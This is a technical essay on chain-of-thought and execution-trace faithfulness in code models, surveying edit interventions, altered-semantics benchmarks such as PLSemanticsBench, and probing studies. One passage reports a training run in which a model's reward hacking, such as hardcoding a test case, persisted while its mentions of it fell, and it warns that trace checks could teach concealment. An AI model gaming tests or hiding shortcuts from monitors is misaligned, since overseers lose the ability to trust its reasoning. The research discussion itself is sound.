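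If the old last pair, (4,10), stays in the trace after the edited pair (3,7), the trace contradicts itself and both 10 and 11 are defensible answers. We have to cut the trace at the edit, as above, or recompute the rest. The edit must also change the answer, which rules out altering a value that the program overwrites before using it. Changing i instead of s tests whether the model follows the control flow. For example, if (4,6) replaces (3,6), the loop has ended and the result is 6.

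The same approach works for other representations:

| Form | Question | Edit | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph | What does total(4) return? | C leads to D instead of back to B | 10, then 1 |
| Intermediate representation | What does total(4) return? | `i2 = i1 + 1` becomes `i2 = i1 + 2` | 10, then 6 |
| Abstract state | Can the result be negative? | The interval for s goes from [0, ∞) to [−5, ∞) | No, then possibly |
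| Loop invariant | What does total(4) return, if i is 4 at the end? | 2s = i(i+1) becomes 2s = i(i−1) | 10, then 6 |
| Semi-formal template | Are the two patches equivalent? | The formula now passes the test of total(−7), and the counterexample is gone | No, then yes |

Researchers first used interventions like these on ordinary written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. They also paraphrased the reasoning to test whether the model had hidden useful information in its exact wording. Paraphrasing would have destroyed such information, but the results gave no sign that the model's accuracy depended much on it.

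A paraphrase is also a useful control for traces. Writing `i=3, s=6` instead of (3,6) changes the text but not the meaning, so the answer should still be 10. If the answer changes, the model is sensitive to the format, so a changed answer after an edit that does alter the meaning is weaker evidence that the model used the trace.

It is often unclear what answer an edited step in ordinary prose implies, but if the representation is formal, a program can compute the answer.

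### Consistency before and after an edit

Somov and colleagues took advantage of this. They chose four tasks in which a fixed function, C, computes the answer from the representation:

| Task | Representation | What C does | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | A true-or-false checklist | Counts the items marked true | Flip an item | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC: check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Derives the verdict | Flip an answer | 178 |
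| TabFact: check a statement against a table | A query | Runs the query | Change a column or an operator | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval: predict a program's output | An execution trace | Works out the return value from the traced values | Change a variable's value | 788 |

Each model first wrote a representation and an answer. The researchers then corrupted the representation if it was right, or replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. With the edited representation in place of the original and the rest of the prompt unchanged, the model then wrote only the answer.

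Let m be the representation that the model wrote and y its answer. Let m* be the edited representation and y* the answer after the edit. For N cases, the scores are:

```
before = (cases where C(m) = y) / N
after  = (cases where C(m*) = y*) / N
both   = (cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*) / N
gap    = before - both
```

In the example above, C(m) is 10 and C(m*) is 11. A model that answers 10 both times is consistent before the edit but not after it.

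Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows six of them on the code-tracing task. The last column divides "both" by "before", which gives the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent:

| Model | Before | After | Both | Stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 13% | 50% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 55% | 35% | 30% | 55% |
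| Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 27% | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 17% | 16% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32% | 29% | 22% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 43% | 72% |

Qwen3-235B looks like the most faithful model in the table before the edit and the least faithful after it. Llama-3.1 70B's answers matched its own traces less often, but those that did usually matched the edited traces too. Llama-3.1 70B also predicted only 48% of outputs correctly, against 71% for Qwen3-235B, and a model has less need of a trace when it can work out the output directly from the code.

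A small gap doesn't prove that the answer depends on the representation. Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on TabFact, but only because its answers never matched its own queries. A report on a pipeline should therefore give the scores as well as the gap.

Across the twelve models, the gap averaged about 24 percentage points on code tracing, 24 on fact-checking, 18 on chemistry grading and 7 on TabFact. On chemistry grading, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. These small gaps make sense because the grade is the number of ticked items, which a model can't easily work out without the checklist.

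Deleting the representation can show that a model doesn't need it. In fact-checking, the models got 82% of the verdicts right on average with no checklist and 59% when they filled one in, so they had another way to reach the verdict. A representation can also improve a model's answers without determining them. On TabFact, writing a query raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, but the answers were consistent with the query both before and after it was edited in only about 22% of cases.

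The models also responded differently to corrections and corruptions. In one of the paper's examples, a function converts "hi" to capitals and adds an exclamation mark. The model's trace leaves out the capitals, and it answers "hi!". When the researchers supply a trace containing "HI", the model should change its answer to "HI!". In most cases, models followed a corruption that spoiled a right answer more often than a correction that repaired a wrong one. This is a problem for any pipeline that relies on an engineer fixing a faulty trace to improve the answer. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could only test corrections on cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

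### Bypass or difficulty

The scores count an answer of 12 as a failure, even if the model tried to continue from (3,7) and added wrongly. To remove this problem, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that computes C. The model passes the representation to the tool, and the tool's output counts as the answer. The gap then fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task.

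Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, meaning that the models had trouble working out what the edited representation implied. But for code tracing, they say that the stronger Qwen models actively bypassed the trace and that the tool blocked this shortcut.

The tool experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tool removes both the calculation and the shortcut, so the model only has to copy the trace into the tool call. For the strongest code models, though, other evidence points towards bypass. Qwen3-235B should be better than Qwen-3 1.7B at finishing a calculation, but it was consistent after the edit in only 17% of cases, compared with 26% for the smaller model. The remaining calculation can also be trivial. In one example, the edit changes y from 4 to 7, and the only step left is to double it. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation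 for the smallest models, whose answers often disagreed even with their own unedited traces.

A better test would give the model the same calculation with no conflict between the trace and the program. If `total` started with s = 1, its correct trace would be (0,1), (1,2), (2,4), (3,7) and its result 11. If a model answers 11 here but answers 10 when we edit the original trace to (3,7), it can do the calculation, so it must have bypassed the edited trace.

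Training on traces may make a model more likely to use them. When Code World Model wrote a wrong line in its trace of one of Rahmani's long programs, every later state was wrong too, because the model continued from its mistake instead of going back to the program. Rahmani did not insert errors into correct traces, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do with a mistake it hadn't made itself.

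### When ignoring a trace is good judgement

One objection to corrupting a trace is that the program is still in the prompt, so a careful engineer would see that s should be 6 after the third pass and answer 10. The standard prompt in *Breaking the Chain* included no warning that someone might have edited the trace, and no instructions for what to do if the trace didn't match the program.

Good judgement probably isn't the whole explanation. A model that followed the representation only when it was correct would follow corrections more often than corruptions, but most of the models followed corruptions more often. A test that avoids the objection altogether would still be more convincing, and there are several ways to design one.

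The simplest option is to test only corrections. A corrected trace agrees with the program, so there is no good reason for the model to ignore it. But this test covers only cases where the model made a mistake, and a model that then gets the right answer may have worked it out from the program on the second attempt rather than from the corrected trace.

Hiding the program also removes the conflict, but if the model normally sees the program, we learn only that it can use the trace when it has nothing else.

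We can also edit a value that the program doesn't determine. Suppose `total` reads n from a configuration file that the model can't see, and the trace records that n was 4. We can replace that trace with one for n = 5, which ends in (5,15). The new trace is consistent with the program, so the answer should change from 10 to 15. This is probably the best design where it is possible, because the model can still see the program but has to take the value from the trace.

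The last option is to tell the model which source to trust, and Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts that do this. In one, they warned that someone might have altered the representation and told the model to prefer it in a conflict. In the other, they called the representation "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said that only compliance counted. These prompts made little difference on code tracing. Qwen3-235B stayed consistent both before and after the edit in about 15% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 30%. A model that still answers 10 after such an instruction isn't using good judgement about what the user asked for.

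With the strongest prompt, the share of fact-checking cases that were consistent both before and after rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B, but fell from 10% to 1% for Qwen3-235B. Anyone who relies on a prompt like this should test it on the exact model and task they are using.

### Making the answer depend on the representation

The most reliable way to make the answer depend on the representation is still to have a tool, such as an interpreter or a solver, do the last step, but this can lower accuracy. On code tracing, the average share of correct answers fell from 40% to 30% with the tool, and for Qwen3-235B it fell from 71% to 58%. Part of the drop probably comes from the dependence itself, since a model that answers without the tool can still give the right output after a wrong trace. Badly written tool calls may also account for some of it. The lower accuracy may be worth accepting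 when users inspect the trace, because a mistake in the trace now shows up in the answer.

As with a verified invariant, the tool's answer reveals little about how the model found the representation. A model might guess that the sum is 10 and write a trace that ends in 10. The tool's answer would then depend on a trace that the model had written to fit its guess.

When no tool can compute the answer, training may help make the model's answer depend on the representation. Somov and colleagues used preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes one of them more likely. Each prompt contained an edited representation, and training favored the response that followed the edit over one that repeated the original answer.

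| Model and task | Consistent before and after, untrained | Consistent before and after, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, code tracing | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, code tracing | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen-3 8B, chemistry grading | 52% | 73% |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 31% | 29% |

The gains on code tracing are modest, and the Llama result varied a lot across three training runs. On fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% without making it follow edits more often. A model trained to follow false traces may also become less likely to notice its own mistakes, which the experiment didn't test.

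### Reasoning models

Somov and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models, and the other models in their study had no such mode. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, and they may treat an edited step differently.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models by planting a flawed argument at the start of each model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. For `total`, the argument might be that the loop stops when i reaches n − 1, so total(4) is 6. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, law and writing code. The researchers counted only cases where the planted argument supported a different conclusion from the one the model had reached without it.

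To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

- Its reasoning and its answer support the same conclusion, or it openly identifies the error that made it change its mind. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers inserted the flawed argument. Some were what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, in which the model accepts the argument and then gives the right answer without mentioning the flaw. In our example, the model would agree that the loop stops early and then answer 10.

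These conditions only partly avoid the objection about good judgement. A model that writes "the loop actually runs until i equals n" and then answers 10 meets the first condition. But if its final reasoning and answer are the same as they were without the planted argument, it fails the second, even though it did the right thing. The 49.7% figure therefore probably includes some sensible behaviour, although inconsistency was the more common cause of failure.

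Writing code scored lowest of the seven areas, with 24.2% of cases faithful, compared with 70.2% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can defend several conclusions in a legal argument, but has to fix any error in code to get a working program, and often does so without mentioning it. The models wrote programs instead of predicting their output, so the score doesn't transfer directly to traces. The result does show that reasoning models can also give answers that their written reasoning doesn't support.

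Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful either, since Qwen3-32B scored 73.3% overall and the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%.

This kind of test is harder to run on closed models, because providers often don't let users edit the model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument in a later message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said. A pipeline with separate calls avoids this problem, because its second call receives the representation as input anyway.

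### Training can weaken the link

Reinforcement learning may make models less faithful in this sense. Han and colleagues found that adding it after fine-tuning on worked examples lowered the share of faithful cases from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest the cause is the reward, which mostly depends on the format and the final answer. A model can earn it even if its reasoning supports a different answer.

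Adding a penalty for bad reasoning can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write `total` might add `if n == 4: return 10` because the only test is `total(4)`.

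According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. The pressure seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it continued to take them.

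A penalty on the content of traces could have a similar effect in a code pipeline. The model might learn to write traces that pass every check while still getting its answers some other way. Comparing the traces with an interpreter's output wouldn't reveal this, because the traces would look better than before. Anyone who trains a model on the results of such checks should therefore repeat the interventions after training, using programs and edits the training didn't include.

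## Checking whether the model applies rules or recalls patterns

A model can write an accurate trace without following the program. Loops that add up the numbers from 1 to n are common in textbooks and repositories, so a model asked to trace total(4) could produce (0,0), (1,1), (2,3), (3,6), (4,10) from memory. That trace would pass a check against an interpreter, and editing it would only test how the model uses it afterwards.

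We can test whether a model applies rules or recalls patterns by changing the language's rules and putting the new ones in the prompt. If + means subtraction, the program `x = 5; y = x + 2` sets y to 3. A model that answers 7 has recalled the ordinary meaning of + instead of applying the new rule.

Suppose + and − swap meanings in `total`, and so do > and <. The loop now runs while n is less than i, and each pass subtracts 1 from i and then subtracts i from s. total(4) returns 0, because 4 is not less than 0. total(−4) returns 10, with the (i, s) trace (0,0), (−1,1), (−2,3), (−3,6), (−4,10). Under the ordinary rules, total(4) returns 10 and total(−4) returns 0.

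total(0) returns 0 under both sets of rules, so a correct answer doesn't show which set the model used. If only + changes, total(4) can't be used either, because i falls from 0 to −1, −2 and so on, always stays below n, and the loop never ends. Wrong answers can also have different causes. An answer of 10 for total(4) under the swapped rules suggests that the model recalled the usual pattern, whereas an answer of 6 may be an error in applying the swapped rules.

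If every problem uses the same swap, a model could learn that swap in training. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids this in a set of maths word problems by giving each one its own meanings for the four arithmetic operators. In one problem, + might mean a + b − 2, so 5 + 2 equals 5.

### PLSemanticsBench

The most thorough test of this kind for code is PLSemanticsBench, which Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Its programs are in C\*, a small C-like language with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if statements and loops, but no functions or arrays.

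The prompt includes a formal semantics, which is a set of rules defining what each part of the language does. One version uses small-step rules, each of which describes a single elementary step. The rule for addition looks roughly like this:

```
      v3 = v1 + v2
-----------------------
(v1 + v2, state)  →  v3
```

The condition is above the line and the step below it. Other rules look up variables and evaluate each side of the + first. The second version uses the K framework, a system for defining languages with rewriting rules. K rules are coarser because the framework handles some intermediate steps itself.

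Each semantics comes in three variants. The standard variant gives every symbol its usual meaning. The swapped variant exchanges the meanings of + and −, * and /, < and >, <= and >=, == and !=, and "and" and "or". The third variant replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appear in training data, so models should have no learned associations with them.

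The programs come in three sets of increasing complexity:

| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand from coding problems | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Translated from C++ by a language model | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Generated at random by a fuzzer | 165 | 794 | 190 |

There are three tasks. Take a program that sets n to 1 and adds 1 to it while n < 5:

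1. **Final state.** What are the variables at the end? Here n is 5.
2. **Rule selection.** If n is 2, which rules evaluate `n = (n + 1)`, and in what order? In the K version, the answer is rule 1 (look up a variable), rule 3 (add) and rule 21 (assign).
3. **Full trace.** Which rule applies at each step of the whole run, and what is the state after it?

A model could fail all three because it can't read the notation. To rule this out, Thimmaiah and colleagues first had the models match rules with plain English descriptions in five-option multiple-choice questions. Most models scored close to 100%, even for the altered rules.

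### Results by model

The paper's summary gives accuracy on final states as up to 90% under standard rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules change or the programs become more complex. Individual models differ a great deal. These are the scores for the hand-adapted programs with K rules:

| Model | No rules given | Standard | Swapped | New letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
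| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 68% | 78% | 2% | 38% |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative. With new letters, a model has to look up every symbol, so if unfamiliar rules were the only difficulty, the new letters should be at least as hard as the swapped operators. The swap is harder for every model in the table except Gemini, so the old meanings must be interfering.

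Reasoning step by step doesn't prevent this, since a model can use the wrong meaning of + at every step. Llama's score under standard rules rose from 29% to 75% with step-by-step reasoning, but its score under swapped rules was 4% without it and 3% with it.

The style of the rules also affects scores unpredictably. Switching to small-step rules lowered QwQ's score under the swap from 71% to 7% but raised o3-mini's from 41% to 63%. A single altered-semantics score is therefore an unreliable basis for ranking models.

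Models make more errors on complex programs even when the rules are standard. On the fuzzer's programs with K rules, Gemini got 69% of final states right, GPT-5-mini 51% and QwQ 16%. Swapping the operators lowered these scores to 26%, 14% and 0%. Gemini scored 73% on the same programs with no rules in the prompt, so most of its drop from 100% to 69% isn't caused by having to follow unusual rules.

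Rule selection was easier for the strongest models because it doesn't involve tracking how variables change. With K rules, Gemini scored 99% under standard rules and 98% under the swap. GPT-5-mini fell from 92% to 83%, and o3-mini from 93% to 65%.

The models found full traces far harder. Only four of the eleven wrote any correct traces, even though this task used only the hand-adapted programs. Gemini did best, scoring 25% under all three variants of the K rules. With small-step rules, it scored 32% under the standard variant and 35% under the other two. Altering the rules didn't lower its scores, so recalling familiar patterns probably isn't what limits its accuracy on traces.

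Much of the gap between Gemini's 99% on final states and its 32% on traces is due to strict scoring, which counts a trace as wrong if it contains a single wrong rule or value. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would get only 36% of 20-step traces entirely right.

### Later results

The strongest models tested in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025. The same group studied the question again with a simpler task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). A model only has to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, name the rule the program breaks. Marinov and colleagues took 491 valid C\* programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a misplaced `break`, a misplaced `continue`, a division by zero, a remainder by zero and an undeclared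 variable.

They tested only open models. These are the scores of the three best on the hand-adapted programs and the fuzzer's programs, again with K rules:

| Model and programs | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, hand-adapted | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B, hand-adapted | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, hand-adapted | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, fuzzer | 89% | 58% | 68% |
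| Ministral 3 14B, fuzzer | 88% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fuzzer | 73% | 48% | 24% |

Models scored about 80% under the swap, but a model could score nearly the same by ignoring the new rules. Only one of the five faults, division by zero, involves a symbol that the swap affects, so a model that read every program in the ordinary way would still judge roughly five of every six correctly, or 83%. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, which fits this explanation.

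Across all the models, the median drop on the hand-adapted programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones. This is the reverse of the PLSemanticsBench result. The new symbols also replace `break` and `continue`, which the swap leaves unchanged, and models became much worse at spotting the two faults involving those keywords.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on five esoteric programming languages. The models received documentation for each language and had to write programs in it. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting solved 2.5% of them in Brainfuck from the documentation alone. The best result for any model in any of the esoteric languages was 11.2%, after up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter.

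These languages are hard for people too, so the low scores reflect more than a failure to apply rules. The scores also changed greatly once the models had better tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents files, a command line and a way to run their programs in four of the same languages. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

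The two strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, then tested and fixed those programs. This is a very effective way to complete the task, but the 99.7% result therefore doesn't measure how well the model can trace a Brainfuck program without running it.

Neither of the two C\* studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped very little on short programs with swapped operators, so newer models probably do well on those too. Long programs with altered rules are a more useful test for newer models.

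### What strange rules reveal about ordinary code

Low scores on programs with swapped rules, such as + meaning subtraction, don't show that a model's traces of ordinary code are wrong. In ordinary code, recalled patterns usually give the same answer as the rules, so a model that relies on those patterns is usually still right.

They do show that a correct ordinary trace is weak evidence that the model worked through the rules. The cases to worry about are those where local code departs from what is usual, and such cases aren't rare. Thimmaiah and colleagues point to operator overloading, which lets programmers redefine an operator for their own types. This is valid Python:

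```
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
        return X(self.v - other.v)
```

With this class, `(X(5) + X(2)).v` is 3. Most overloading is less misleading, but earlier sections gave two realistic examples of the same problem, Django's own `format` function and the different meanings of `%` in Python, Lean and Rust.

The overloaded class is also convenient for testing a pipeline, because an ordinary Python interpreter can produce the correct trace. A builder could run the same short programs with normal integers and with a class like `X`, then compare the model's accuracy on each.

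A test can stay closer to ordinary work by using two plausible rules, so that a failure can't be explained by the task being strange. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) describes 20 types of task in which the written description leaves one rule open, such as how to treat duplicates or the ends of an interval. Each prompt includes test cases that fit one rule or the other, and the researchers check which rule the model's program follows on 30 new inputs. For `total`, the description might be "add up the numbers up to n", with tests showing total(4) = 10 in one prompt (n included) and total(4) = 6 in the other (n excluded). A model that includes n both times hasn't followed the tests.

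A model can follow one local definition and reject another. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) redefines AB in Boolean algebra to mean "A or B" instead of "A and B", and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition, the expression is always true. GPT and Gemini models answered B, which is right only under the usual meaning. A Claude model followed this definition but rejected one that redefined the NAND operator, and used the standard truth table instead.

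A pipeline that has to handle unusual rules can have the model write them as a program. *Code over Words* (2026) does this for games whose rules change. The model turns the current state and rules into a Python function that computes the next state, and an ordinary planner uses the function to choose moves. The training examples include pairs with identical boards and contradictory rules, so the model has to write different code for the same picture. For C\*, the model would write a small interpreter from the supplied rules. A mistake about + would then be in one line, where a test can find it, instead of recurring throughout a trace.

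### Probes and what they can learn by themselves

Tests with altered rules cover only what a model writes. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from these numbers while the model stays unchanged. For `total`, we could record a model's activations at each loop test in thousands of runs and train a probe to predict s from them. If the probe predicts s accurately on new runs, the activations contain enough information to determine s.

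The model may not have computed s, though. Suppose the activations only record i, the number of passes the loop has made. A flexible probe could learn from its training examples that s is i(i+1)/2 and do the calculation itself. Its accuracy would be high even if nothing in the model represented s. Linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, are less prone to this, but they can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

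One standard control, by Hewitt and Liang, gives each word a random label and trains a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to learn.

### Program states in a small model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a control better suited to code. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The language had five commands (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up) and no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the resulting final grids, but never the grids in between.

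By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new pairs of starting and final grids. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict, after each command, the robot's position relative to the start, its direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes became more accurate during the second half of training, closely tracking the model's ability to write correct programs.

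The model's activations might still have contained only a list of the commands so far, with the probe learning to interpret them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, much as PLSemanticsBench does, but for the probe instead of the model. They kept the programs and activations the same, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

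| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every type of probe scored higher on the original meanings, which is good evidence that the model's activations reflect what the commands do. But the differences are much smaller than the scores. One probe reached 82.3% on the original meanings, but a probe of the same type reached 76.1% on meanings that the model had never encountered, so the 82.3% alone doesn't show that the model keeps a detailed record of the robot's state. Without a control, we can't tell how much of a probe's accuracy to credit to the model.

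The experiment shows that a model can learn something about program states from text that never describes them. The model was trained only on a tiny language, so the result doesn't establish how much a large code model learns this way.

### Variable roles and middle layers

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for a more abstract property in real code, the role each variable plays. They used a list of eleven roles from research on how programmers think. In `total`, `i` is a "stepper" because it moves through predictable values, `s` is a "gatherer" because it accumulates them, and `n` is a "fixed value".

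Vasson and colleagues used static analysis rules to label about 1.7 million variables by role, in 126,926 files in five programming languages. They then trained linear probes on the activations of five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each test pair contained a variable with a given role and a similar variable without it. The probes had an average precision of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50.

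As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on only the variable's name or the text of the code. The probes outscored these classifiers for every role and model, though sometimes only narrowly. For variables that hold the best value found so far, the probes scored 0.95 and the classifier trained on the code's text scored 0.90.

A harder test edits the program so that the variable loses its role. For instance, changing `s = s + i` to `s = i` leaves the code looking similar, but s no longer accumulates anything. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of 1,698 such pairs, compared with 75% for the classifier that read the code. But in yes-or-no classification, they labeled the variable as still having its role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. Their scores fell after the edit, but usually not by enough to change the classification. A monitoring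 tool built on these probes would therefore be wrong about most edits of this kind, despite the probes' high precision on the first test.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the information was used, Vasson and colleagues changed the activations of three of the models as they wrote programs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Removing a feature linked to a role eliminated that role from the program in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those 244 programs passed their tests. Removing randomly chosen features eliminated the role and left a program that passed its tests about as often. Most of the removals seem to have damaged the model's coding in general instead of changing how it used one variable.

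Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, studied where in a model the abstract content of a program appears. They compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations for a function with its activations for the same function with renamed variables and for versions in other programming languages. The activations were most alike in layers 8 to 15. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the corresponding layers were 31 to 43.

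Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict each token's syntax-tree node type. The probe was accurate in the early layers, least accurate around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and more accurate again near the end. They conclude that the middle layers represent what the code does in a way that is largely independent of the programming language, and that the last layers turn this representation back into specific syntax. The drop in probe accuracy is weaker evidence than the similarity, because the middle layers could still encode details of syntax in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

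Their most direct evidence comes from switching neurons off. Disabling 315 neurons in Llama that responded mainly to Go cut its success rate on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its rate on Python problems fell from 46.3% to 44.5%. Disabling the same number of random neurons left Go at 32.9%. The languages aren't always this separate, since disabling Llama's Python neurons also ruined its JavaScript. These results concern which language the model can write and don't test whether the middle layers track a program's values.

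### Connecting an internal state to a written trace

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't tell us whether a written trace reports what the model computed. Suppose a model has written the trace of total(4) as far as (3,6). An experiment to connect the trace with the activations could go like this:

1. Find the part of the activations that encodes s, using a probe and a control like Jin and Rinard's.
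2. Run the model on a version of `total` that starts with s = 1, whose trace has reached (3,7), and copy that part of its activations into the first run. The written trace still contains 6.
3. Let the model write the next pair. If it writes (4,11), the internal value controls the trace. If it writes (4,10), it may have read the 6 from the text, or the copied part may not be what it uses.
4. Check that i is still right, and that copying a random part of the same size doesn't have the same effect.
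5. Compare the final answer with the trace. If the answer becomes 11 while the trace still ends in (4,10), the trace doesn't describe the computation behind the answer.

Researchers have done parts of this. Jin and Rinard describe an earlier experiment on a model trained on transcripts of Othello games, in which editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its later moves to match. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) copies part of the activations between runs in which a model judges whether code is correct. How strongly the copied part pushes the verdict towards "yes" helps predict whether the program is correct. This connects an internal state to a one-word verdict, but the model writes no trace in between.

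*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) comes closer to testing the written text by replacing the activations at a written explanation and checking whether the claim that follows changes. The model had only two layers and its training examples were synthetic. Replacing activations at the last layer never changed the claim in 64 trials, because that was too late to affect the result. Earlier replacements could change it, but a few produced a claim that matched neither of the two inputs. Copied activations can evidently put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself, which is why the random control in step 4 matters.

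No study of a code model seems to have run the whole experiment. Code World Model would be a natural candidate because its weights are public and its traces have a fixed format, which would let a program compute the correct next line after every change.
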